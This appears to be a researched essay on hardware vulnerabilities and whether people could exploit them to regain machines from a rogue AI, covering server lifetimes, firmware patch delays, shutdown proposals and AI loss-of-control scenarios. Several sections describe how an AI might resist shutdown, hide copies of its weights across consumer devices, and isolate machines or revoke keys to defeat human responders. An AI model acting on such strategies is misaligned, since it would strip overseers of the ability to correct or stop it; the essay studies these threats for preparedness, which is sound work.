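Governments now make similar accusations about hardware used for AI and electricity. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited calls by US lawmakers for chips that can report their location, which some of them want to help enforce export controls. Such a function would be public knowledge, as VIA's was, but a Chinese customer could still reasonably regard it as a way in for a foreign government.

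In May 2025 Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made power inverters and batteries. Inverters connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, and a hidden radio could let someone reach them without passing through the owner's firewall. The sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. An undocumented radio might also be an ordinary part that the maker included for maintenance or forgot to list. As with Supermicro, the public has no specimen to examine, but this claim should be easier to check because a radio module is much easier to find than a changed transistor.

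### Timing

People have to install an implant before they need it. If an AI already controlled the supply and inspection of machines, they would have to get the implant past the AI's checks, except where staff and technicians could still install one by hand.

An implant installed before that time would stay until someone found it or replaced the hardware, but its owner would still have to reach it. The NSA's beacons report over the network, which the AI might control and could watch for unexpected connections. A device with its own radio doesn't need that network. A trigger like A2's needs a program running on the machine. An AI could also search its own hardware the way Domas searched the C3, which might reveal another hidden instruction set but would be unlikely to set off a trigger designed to escape testing.

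If such a machine contained a working implant, an intelligence agency would probably have planted it years earlier for another purpose. The implant would help the people locked out only if the agency were willing to reveal it.

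## How long flawed hardware stays in use, and what protects it meanwhile

A flaw in the silicon lasts until someone takes the machine out of service. How soon that happens depends on the replacement cycle, the time an owner keeps a type of hardware before replacing it.

### How long owners keep their machines

The large cloud companies publish the expected useful life of their servers because they have to spread each server's cost over that period. For several years they raised these estimates. Amazon went from three years to four in 2020, to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. Microsoft moved from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did the same in 2023. Meta set its estimate at five and a half years in January 2025.

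The companies credited the longer server life to better hardware and to software that uses it more efficiently. Assuming a longer life also raises reported profit. Servers that cost $12 billion reduce profit by $3 billion a year if the company spreads the cost over four years, and by $2 billion a year over six.

In its annual report for 2024, Amazon said it was cutting the estimated life of some servers and network equipment back to five years from January 2025, because AI was speeding up the development of new technology. It also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in one quarter. These lifetimes are accounting estimates, so a company may keep a server after writing it off or scrap it sooner.

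Opinions differ most about how long AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run AI models, stay useful. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, writes off its computing equipment over six years. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who had bet against Nvidia, argued that such long write-off periods were unjustified for chips with a product cycle of two to three years. But some old accelerators still find customers. Microsoft's cloud rented out Nvidia's K80, a card from 2014, until 2023.

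NIST's guide to industrial control system security gives typical lifetimes of three to five years for ordinary office technology and 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, for industrial controllers. Many people replace their phones after three or four years but often pass the old ones on to someone else. Since June 2025 the EU has required phone makers to offer operating system updates for at least five years after they stop selling a model.

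The memory shortage that began in the second half of 2025 gives owners a reason to delay replacing flawed hardware. *Memory Shortages Have Destroyed The Consumer Segment As DRAM Prices Surge* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that a 16 GB DDR4 module that used to sell for $60 to $70 cost $137 in the first quarter of 2026 and $207 in the second. Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares how it can retain 95% of server performance* reports that AMD is already economising on memory. The company runs 145 of its own servers with software that moves rarely used data from main memory to cheaper flash storage, and plans to use the software on 2,000 servers in 2027. A delay is plausible, but neither report shows that owners are keeping old machines longer, and the size of any delay is unknown.

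### A fleet of flawed servers

Suppose a company keeps each server for six years and replaces one sixth of them every year. Researchers disclose a flaw that affects all of them, and the manufacturer starts selling corrected chips two years later. Until then, every new server has the flaw too. From year two, each replacement removes a flawed machine. If *L* is the life of a server, *d* the delay before corrected chips arrive and *t* the time since disclosure, the share of the fleet that is still flawed is

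$$1 - \frac{t-d}{L}$$

for any time between *d* and *d* + *L*. At year five this gives 1 − 3/6, so half the fleet is still flawed. The last flawed server is one that the company bought just before the corrected chips arrived, and it leaves at year eight.

The table shows how the result changes with the life of the machine.

| Life of each machine | Flawed at year five | Half replaced | Last one leaves |
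|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (accelerators replaced early) | None | Year 3.5 | Year 5 |
| 6 years (cloud servers) | 50% | Year 5 | Year 8 |
| 15 years (industrial controllers) | 80% | Year 9.5 | Year 17 |

If a memory shortage made the company stop buying servers for a year just as the corrected chips arrived, every later replacement would slip by a year. Half the fleet would still be flawed at year six, and the last flawed server would leave at year nine. Adding many corrected servers would make the flawed share fall faster, but the old machines would stay just as long, and an attacker may need only one of them.

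The delay before corrected chips arrive can matter more than how long machines stay in use. If machines are replaced after three years instead of six, the point at which half have been replaced comes only a year and a half sooner, whereas each extra year of waiting for a corrected chip delays that point by a year.

### What happened with Rowhammer and Spectre

Meltdown fits the example fairly well. Researchers disclosed it in January 2018. Intel was selling desktop processors with a hardware fix by that October, and server processors with a fix from April 2019. If servers stay in use for six years, the last vulnerable ones would have left service around 2025.

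Rowhammer took far longer. Yoongu Kim's group described it in June 2014, and JEDEC added per-row activation counting to the DDR5 standard in April 2024. Manufacturers still have to build the feature into products, and the processor's memory controller has to support it. GPUHammer reported in 2025 that its researchers knew of no commercial system that used it. If suitable servers went on general sale at the start of 2027, a company with a six-year replacement cycle would replace its last old ones at the start of 2033, almost 19 years after the first paper. That estimate also assumes the counters work. DDR4 modules with target row refresh were supposed to prevent Rowhammer, but TRRespass showed that they could still be attacked.

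The six-year countdown has not started for Spectre because every fast commercial processor still has the flaw, almost nine years after its disclosure. The attacks published in 2026 worked on recent Intel designs. AMD's list of processors affected by Interrupt Injection includes Zen 4, which went on sale more than four and a half years after Spectre became public. A company that replaces an affected machine gets better mitigations, but the new machine has the same basic weakness.

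Flawed chips can stay on sale after corrected ones exist. When the checkm8 exploit became public, Apple already sold phones with newer chips that were safe from it, but it went on selling the iPod touch, which has an affected chip, until May 2022. Chips for industrial products stay on sale even longer, because customers who have built a machine around a chip want to keep buying it. Researchers have broken the readout protection of STM32 microcontrollers, which STMicroelectronics promises to supply for at least ten years.

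### A firmware flaw with a slow fix

A firmware flaw can be fixed without new chips, but the fix may have to pass through many companies. In October 2026 TianoCore, an open-source community, disclosed a serious bug in EDK II, the code on which many companies base their server firmware. The bug is in the part that starts a machine over the network, a method data centres use to install or repair servers remotely. That part copied certain incoming messages into a fixed amount of memory without properly checking that they fitted.

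According to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*, an attacker who can send a server such a message at the right moment can crash it. Someone who knows the firmware version well can also run their own code at the processor's highest privilege level. IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* reports that Google's researchers used the bug in a laboratory to start an unsigned operating system, which Secure Boot should have blocked. It dates the bug to April 2008, two years earlier than the first press reports did, and says the affected code had been without a designated maintainer since 2023.

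AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found the bug, which people had missed for 18 years, with little human effort. The next steps were much slower.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Google's search, based on its Gemini models, finds the bug |
| Early September | An unreleased Anthropic model finds it too |
| September | AMI, a firmware supplier, publishes a proposed fix, which reveals where the bug is |
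| 15 October | TianoCore adds the fix to EDK II |
| About a week later | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
| 11–13 November | Dates of the fixed firmware versions that the server maker HPE lists |
| Early December | HPE and Supermicro have updates for several models; progress elsewhere varies |

The dates for the two discoveries and for HPE come from AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News. The researchers had planned to keep the flaw private until January 2027 so that manufacturers could prepare. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* warns that attackers can now study the published fix while most servers still lack it, although nobody was known to have used the flaw.

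The fix has to go through the same slow process as any BIOS update, with an extra step at the start, because each firmware supplier has to add the corrected code to its own product before server makers can use it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) says the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Earlier cases support that estimate. CERT/CC told manufacturers about another firmware flaw on 8 April 2026, according to Sarvepalli, who documents such flaws for the centre. AMI replied the next day, but Cisco's statement is dated 7 September. After researchers found a group of bugs in EDK II's network code in 2023, CERT/CC notified Fujitsu that August, and Fujitsu's statement is dated the following May. These are the dates of public statements, and the fixes may have come earlier or later.

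TechRadar's headline is probably too broad. The number of vulnerable servers is unknown, and Clubic reports that Intel found none among the products it still supports. Intel also said that board makers may have included the component themselves. Servers that no longer get updates from their makers may never receive the fix. If they don't, the firmware bug is as permanent as a flaw in the silicon, and the fleet calculation applies to it too.

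### What owners can do without replacing anything

Owners can protect a flawed machine in several ways while they wait for a fix or a replacement, but most of these measures help against only some attacks.

| Measure | Helps against | Does little against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off features | Network start-up bugs; some leaks related to Spectre | Interposers | Lost speed or convenience |
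| Giving each customer a separate machine | Rowhammer and Spectre attacks by other customers | Anyone with physical access | Idle hardware |
| Moving sensitive work | Any flaw that the new location lacks | Flaws that newer machines share | Planning; crowding on the better machines |
| Revoking keys | Stolen attestation keys; vulnerable signed software | Thefts nobody has noticed | Machines that stop working or lose their trusted status |
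| Watching for errors | Rowhammer; fault injection on installed machines | Spectre; interposers once fitted | Staff to investigate alarms |
| Inspecting machines | Interposers; implants on circuit boards | Changes inside a chip | Staff time and downtime |
| Locking rooms | Fault injection; interposers; open debug ports | Attacks through code or a network; staff with keys | Slower repairs |

Switching off a feature that nobody uses often has no drawback. The simplest protection against the EDK II bug is to disable network start-up where it is not needed and, where it is needed, to isolate the network that serves it. The German hosting company Hetzner, which was still checking its equipment, advised customers on 28 October to avoid restarting machines that start over the network. That advice is hard to follow for long, because updates to the operating system and the BIOS usually need a restart.

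Turning off other features can slow a computer considerably. Many processors let two programs share one core at the same time, which also lets one program observe some of the other's effects on the hardware. In 2019 researchers disclosed a group of Spectre-related flaws in Intel processors that could leak data through this sharing. Apple told Mac owners that complete protection required turning the feature off, which had reduced performance by as much as 40% in its tests.

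A setting may also not work as described. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Riot Games had found a flaw in how some motherboards' firmware sets up the IOMMU. An attacker needed physical access to exploit it. Four board makers each had to fix their own products, and the status of more than a dozen other suppliers was unknown.

Most Rowhammer and Spectre attacks on cloud servers depend on the attacker sharing a machine with the victim, and giving each customer a separate machine removes that opportunity. A customer whose program needs an eighth of a server then has to pay for the whole server. For a company that fills whole servers anyway, as many AI developers do, the extra cost is small. This protection fails if an attacker gets code onto the machine some other way, for example through a bug in the customer's own program.

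Owners can also choose which machines handle sensitive work. In the fleet example, a sixth of the servers have corrected chips by year three. If less than a sixth of the company's work is sensitive, the company can move all of that work to those servers then, five years before it retires the last flawed machine. This works for a flaw like Meltdown but would do little about Spectre, for which the better option is to keep important keys on a separate device that runs nobody else's code.

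Revoking a key tells other machines to stop trusting anything signed with it. Secure start-up similarly uses a list of previously approved programs that a machine must now refuse because they turned out to be vulnerable. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) recommends updating this list to block several manufacturers' signed start-up programs. Sarvepalli warns that a careless change to the list can stop machines from starting, and that administrators sometimes have to update the list of trusted signatures first. The EDK II fix requires no change to keys or certificates.

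Monitoring servers for errors takes little extra effort because most already record them. The records can reveal fault injection as well as Rowhammer. An installed server that kept restarting under fault injection would probably raise an alarm long before the attacker succeeded, though the alarm is no use if the attacker has taken the machine away. Spectre and DDRop leave no such trace, but fitting an interposer requires switching the server off, so an unexplained shutdown of a few minutes is worth investigating.

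An inspector who knows what the inside of a server should look like can find an interposer in a memory slot. If opening and checking one server takes ten minutes, a data centre with 10,000 servers needs about 1,670 hours to check them all once, roughly a year's work for one person. The inspectors need access to every machine, so the owner has to trust them or send them in pairs. Checking a sample takes less time but will probably miss a device planted in a single server.

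Locked rooms, cameras and entry records are the main defence against most of the physical attacks. Large data centres already pay for them, but they are much harder to provide for outdoor equipment, such as a controller in a roadside cabinet or an inverter on a roof. Industrial equipment of this kind also tends to stay in service longest.

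## Could people near the machines use these flaws against an AI that controls them?

An AI with flawless software would still run on chips and circuit boards that people made, and it could not repair those with an update. People near the machines might therefore get in through the hardware. Five things have to be true for this to work:

1. Some flaws remain that software cannot remove.
2. People can reach the machines.
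3. They have the skill and tools to use the flaws, and spare hardware to practise on.
4. Breaking into one machine matters even though the AI runs on many.
5. The AI cannot respond in time.

If each of these five premises independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 17% (0.7⁵). The 70% is invented, and the premises are not really independent. For example, an unattended roadside controller is easy to reach and hard to guard, but taking it over would do little to an AI that runs in data centres.

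Researchers who study responses to a rogue AI (one that acts outside human control) have mostly looked at containing it or shutting it down. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, mentions "hardware-based options" only as a subject for future work. The best evidence for the first premise is the hardware research itself.

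### Flaws that remain, and whom they help

The first premise is the best supported. Even the best programmer can't rewrite a boot ROM or add counters to memory modules already in service. But an AI could shorten the list of usable flaws. GDDRHammer and GeForge take over a whole computer only if the IOMMU is off, and Eclypsium's attack on model weights also relied on protective settings that the operator had left off. A careful AI would turn such protections on everywhere.

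Many of the remaining flaws would not help people who are locked out. Rowhammer and Spectre need a program already running on the machine. The published interposer attacks need control of the operating system as well as a device in the memory slot, and an implant has to be installed beforehand. That leaves glitches at start-up, programming errors in boot ROMs, debug ports with weak locks, and management controllers (BMCs) that grant access to a technician who is physically present.

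The AI, on the other hand, could use Rowhammer and Spectre, because neither requires physical access. It could try them on any computer where it can run a program, including those that people use to organise against it. In 2026 one AI model found hundreds of bugs in Firefox, and models from two companies independently found a server firmware bug that people had missed for 18 years. Those were mistakes in code, so they do not show that an AI can discover a new flaw in silicon. But finding weak memory cells, or kernel code that leaks under Spectre, is like finding software bugs in that it is a long search in which the computer can check each result. These two flaws favour whichever side already has programs on more machines, which in this scenario is the AI.

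### Who can reach the machines

A large data centre lets in its own staff, contractors and the manufacturers' technicians. An AI that runs the access system decides whose pass works, but it cannot lock everyone out if it needs people to replace failed parts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure on which an advanced AI depends: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. According to Gruetzemacher, an AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough to keep it running in a single region.

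While people still do the repairs, the AI has to let some of them in, and it cannot be certain what each will do inside. It could send them in pairs and watch them on camera. Vermeer's worst case is an AI that can survive without human maintainers, and such an AI could keep everyone out of a guarded building.

Robots would then have to do the technicians' work. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, think it plausible that someone will build a generally capable robot in the near future, although many problems remain in making its software practical. They note that millions of simpler robots, such as drones and self-driving vehicles, are already in use, but most of these could not replace a memory module.

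Several companies keep their equipment in a shared facility, so more people have a legitimate reason to be there. Field equipment, such as a pump controller or a roof-mounted inverter, may have no staff nearby.

| Site | Who normally gets in | What limits them | What one machine offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded data centre | Staff, contractors, manufacturers' technicians | Guards, locked doors, cameras, entry records | Computing power, keys, perhaps part of the AI |
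| Shared facility | The same, plus customers visiting their own equipment | Locks between one customer's equipment and another's | Whatever that customer runs there |
| Unattended field equipment | Owners and utility workers; often others too | A lock, perhaps an alarm | Control of one piece of equipment |

The people trying to get back into a machine would often have a right to be near it. A water company's engineers hold the keys to its pumping stations, and a householder owns the inverter on the roof. The second premise is therefore easy to accept for field equipment. For a guarded data centre, it depends on whether the AI still needs human technicians. Machines that are easier to reach usually matter less to the AI, so the second premise tends to hold where the fourth fails.

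### Skill, and computers that people can trust

Few people can carry out these attacks, and they usually need time to prepare. Attackers may have to adapt a glitch or an interposer to each new model of machine, and a failed attempt can ruin the chip, so they would need spare machines of the same model. Common servers and laptops are not hard to get, but if a company makes a chip only for its own data centres, outsiders would have none to practise on.

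They would also need computers that the AI had not tampered with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which about 50 people, in four groups, played senior US officials during a cyberattack that turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. Players in one group noted that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the officials could not rely on ordinary communications. Someone looking up a research paper, downloading software for a measuring instrument or asking an AI assistant for help would have the same problem.

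Offline equipment removes part of the problem. An engineer can use an oscilloscope or a debug adapter with a computer that has no network connection, and can read the research on paper. But the computer must have been clean when it was last connected, which its owner may not be able to check. People would also lose the AI tools that now do much of the search for vulnerabilities. The firmware bug found in 2026 illustrates how slow the work can be without them.

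Groups in different places would need to communicate without the AI listening. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, the summary of another RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, block radio signals, and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Their last defence is a one-time pad, a list of random digits that only the two of them have.

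To send the digit 7, Alice adds the next digit on the pad, for example 5, and keeps only the last digit of the sum, which is 2. Bob subtracts 5 and gets 7 back. In general, with message digit *m* and pad digit *k*, Alice sends

$$c = (m + k) \bmod 10$$

AIvan sees only the 2. The message could be 7 with a pad digit of 5, or 1 with a pad digit of 1, and each of the ten possible messages fits exactly one pad digit. The pad digits are all equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing about the message from the 2, however much intelligence or computing power it has. The method works only if the pad is truly random, stays secret and is as long as everything the two people will ever send, and if they use each digit once. They also need a safe way to share the pad, such as handing it over in person, so two people who prepared could coordinate this way but strangers in different cities could not.

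*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online forum reply to the RAND report, objects that human attackers have already defeated most of these safeguards. It cites Stuxnet, malicious software that reached computers with no internet connection, and argues that deceiving the people involved gets around both radio shielding and encryption. Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not claim that any of their defences is perfect, but argue that each one takes the AI time and effort to overcome and makes people more likely to notice. They also think that persuading people is an unreliable method for an AI, especially if a system requires several people to agree.

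If an AI had a 20% chance of winning over each key holder, and the attempts were independent, its chance of winning over all four members of a group would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A single informer, however, is enough to expose a secret group. If each of ten members had a 5% chance of telling the AI about the plan, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A hardware attack needs people who know the chip, people who can reach the machine and people who supply equipment, so the group would probably not be small.

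The third premise is therefore plausible for experts who already have a laboratory and know one another. Other people would struggle to learn the skills after their computers had become unreliable.

### One machine among many

An AI can run in many places at once. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, gives this as a reason people may be unable to unplug an AI, since a decentralised system has no central switch. A hardware attack faces the same difficulty because it takes over one machine at a time.

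Suppose the AI runs on 10,000 servers and does nothing to stop 20 skilled teams from each breaking into two servers a day. The teams would need 250 days to get through them all, and the AI could keep pace by adding 40 servers a day.

An attack on one machine could still matter for four reasons.

The machine may hold a key that others trust, such as the master key that the Secret cryptocurrency network's validators shared, or a key that a manufacturer put in every unit of a product.

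A compromised machine may control other machines. For example, someone who takes over a server that manages a data centre's baseboard management controllers could restart thousands of computers or install new software on them.

A single controller may be the only thing connected to a piece of equipment. Someone who takes over the controller that operates a valve can open that valve, no matter how many copies of the AI exist elsewhere.

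A machine that runs the AI may contain information about it. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted to capture versions of the AI and study them, because they could not choose a response without knowing what the AI was. A server that runs the model may hold a copy of its weights, but the largest models are spread over many processors, so one machine might hold only part of them.

The first two reasons depend on how the AI has arranged its systems. An AI that expected physical attacks would avoid giving many machines the same key or letting one server control all the others. But it would inherit whatever the previous owners had shared between machines, and it might not have had time to rebuild everything it took over.

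Copies may also survive where nobody would look for them. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once people relax their precautions. Gruetzemacher notes that this setup would be slow to run and would require access to large numbers of devices. If it worked, breaking into any single machine would reveal at most a fragment of the weights.

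### What the AI can do without a patch

The AI cannot repair a boot ROM, but it can change how the rest of its machines treat the one under attack.

| Response | What it helps prevent | What it cannot stop or undo |
|---|---|---|
| Notice restarts or a sensor alarm | Hours of repeated glitching on an installed machine | Attacks that leave no trace; work on a stolen machine |
| Cut the machine off from the network | Use of the machine as a way into others | Control of equipment wired directly to it |
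| Revoke its keys | Other machines trusting it | Reading data that the old keys already unlock |
| Move its work elsewhere | Loss of the service | The loss of tasks tied to the place, such as running a pump |
| Send guards, robots or cooperating people | Attacks that take longer than they need to arrive | An attack that has already finished |

In the earlier example of a glitch that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, an attacker left alone with the server has a 95% chance of success within 50 minutes. If the AI cuts the server off and revokes its keys after ten unexplained restarts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. To get back to 95%, the attacker would have to try about 300 servers, and nearly every one would raise an alarm. The attacker could keep glitching a server after the AI had cut it off, but success would then give them an isolated machine, little more than they would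 get by unplugging it.

A lower limit would catch attackers sooner, but the AI would also lose healthy machines that happened to crash. Several attacks would not reach the limit. A boot ROM exploit that works every time needs only one restart, and a machine that someone has carried away sends no alarms.

The AI can respond over a network within seconds, and Gruetzemacher notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. To respond physically, though, it has to wait for someone or something to reach the machines. Guards might unknowingly help it by following instructions that seem to come from their employer. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues describe hijacked robots as the equivalent of an insider threat wherever people use robots. They worry most about future robots that combine mobility, dexterity and enough computing power to act by themselves. They also think that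 existing good practice, if properly applied, could reduce the risk from most robots.

So the fifth premise fails for most attacks on a networked server in a data centre, because the AI can isolate the server faster than people can use it. The premise is more plausible for a remote controller or a machine that people have already removed.

### Why not switch the machine off?

Anyone who can attach equipment to a server can also unplug it, which takes seconds, needs no practice and works on every server model. Unplugging it is better than pressing the power button, because a BMC keeps running while the server is connected to power. Breaking in is worth the trouble only when shutting the server down would not give people what they want.

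An encrypted disk stays encrypted when the power goes off. People who want to read its records of what the AI has been doing, or find a password that works elsewhere, would have to extract the disk's key. The Berlin attack on AMD's security module did this for disks that relied on the module alone. But an AI that expected theft could keep the keys on another server and release them only while the machine was where it should be.

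**False attestation.** If the AI's machines accepted only computers with a valid attestation, people could use a stolen attestation key to get their own computer accepted. Locked-out people could steal the key without touching the AI's machines, by using an interposer on a server they had bought, where they control the operating system. The AI could protect itself by accepting only specific processors it already knew, as several cryptocurrency networks are starting to do.

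A hidden listener could learn what the AI was planning, whereas the AI would notice an unplugged server immediately. However, most of the physical attacks begin with a restart or shutdown, so the AI would probably notice the start of the attack even if it could not detect what followed. An implant installed years earlier would be better for listening unnoticed.

**Keeping a service running.** If an AI controls a water pump, switching off its controller may stop the water. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that some tasks, such as driving, have to pass to another system when an AI shuts down. People could break into the controller to remove the AI and keep the pump running. But they could often do the same with far less skill by operating the pump by hand or fitting a new controller. Breaking in is better only where the equipment has no manual mode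 and nobody has a spare controller.

The last case matters most because shutting down infrastructure can do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher ranks responses in three classes. The mildest affects at most one data centre, the next restricts networks and computing more widely, and the most severe is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power. Gruetzemacher expects the third to affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water, and would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose control permanently.

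There are also good reasons to doubt that shutdown would work. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it depends on people identifying the danger in time, tracing it to machines they can reach, and stopping it without causing something worse. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* adds that the AI may resist, since it cannot achieve its goals while switched off. But a hardware attack also requires people to find the right machine in time, and the AI has just as much reason to resist it, so a hardware attack will usually fail when shutdown fails for these reasons.

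Hardware flaws may be more useful after a shutdown. Once people have cut the power and the network connection, the AI can no longer respond, and experts can take as long as they need. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it, and warns that relaxing precautions before it is neutralised could put everyone back where they started. People would have to check which machines still contained copies, without trusting the software installed on them. On a machine that will start only the AI's own software, a boot ROM flaw could let them run their own inspection program. Nobody seems to have tested this. It would also be slow across many machines, and for many of them replacing the disk or the whole computer would be easier.

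### The case for preparing in advance

Vermeer's study covers three measures that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, but all three look unreliable.

One way to attack an AI that controls the machines would be to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses to the ground and might destroy electronics there. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. The pulses could also damage power grids, so people might suffer more than an AI that had shielded robots or backups.

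The second option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. It includes more than 1,500 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and private connections that bypass both. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses would be more feasible, since 12 organisations run its most important servers, and nine of them are based in the US. But the names exist because people find them easier to remember than numbers, and an AI could use the numbers directly.

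The third is to release other AI programs to find and delete the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer considers this more likely to work but highly speculative. A program under tight human control might lose to one without such limits, although the controlled program could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power.

The study excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks are probably essential to any overall strategy. Vermeer expects such measures to be better than a nuclear pulse where people can identify specific targets. The study shows how hard it would be to stop an AI that had already spread around the world, but it does not assess what people near particular machines could do.

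The players in the RAND exercise addressed that question more directly. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed. They wanted to be able to shut down particular robots, vehicles and control systems, but did not know which were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because an AI might have compromised any switch that relied on software. Players also asked for backups of critical infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis. The exercise did not test whether any of these measures would work. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

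Two of the groups discussed what the public should do, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck systems the country needed for its recovery. This matters for hardware attacks too, because most people who can reach field equipment can't reliably tell which machines the AI controls.

Several proposals would prepare for a shutdown before anyone needs one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments halt advanced AI development on demand. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, point out that authorities have to know where AI chips are before they can inspect them or turn them off. They rate inspections and controls at data centres as technically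 ready, but not location tracking or usage limits built into the chips. They recommend starting to track chips soon, because tracking will become harder the longer governments wait.

Gruetzemacher relies most on physical limits, arguing that people do not have to be cleverer than the AI if their defences rest on physical and mathematical constraints that no intelligence can get around. The paper suggests that every large power system keep a hand-operated rapid shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and that restarting it require two people to be present. It also suggests that autonomous robots stop working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permission enforced by the robot's hardware.

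The hand-operated shutdown is a strong idea because it needs only a physical action that can't be interrupted. The second proposal depends on the kind of hardware that researchers keep breaking. An AI with robots or human helpers could glitch the chip that checks the permission, just as the Berlin researchers glitched AMD's boot ROM, and it might be able to exploit a bug in the checking code without either. The permission could still slow the AI down, since the AI would have to defeat the check on each robot unless the robots shared a key.

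*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* supports securing the world's infrastructure but argues that this could take years, which would be too long if AI improved quickly. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

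Built-in switches would spread especially slowly, because industrial controllers can stay in service for 15 years. If governments required a physical switch in every new controller from the start of 2027, about half of those in use would still lack one in 2034.
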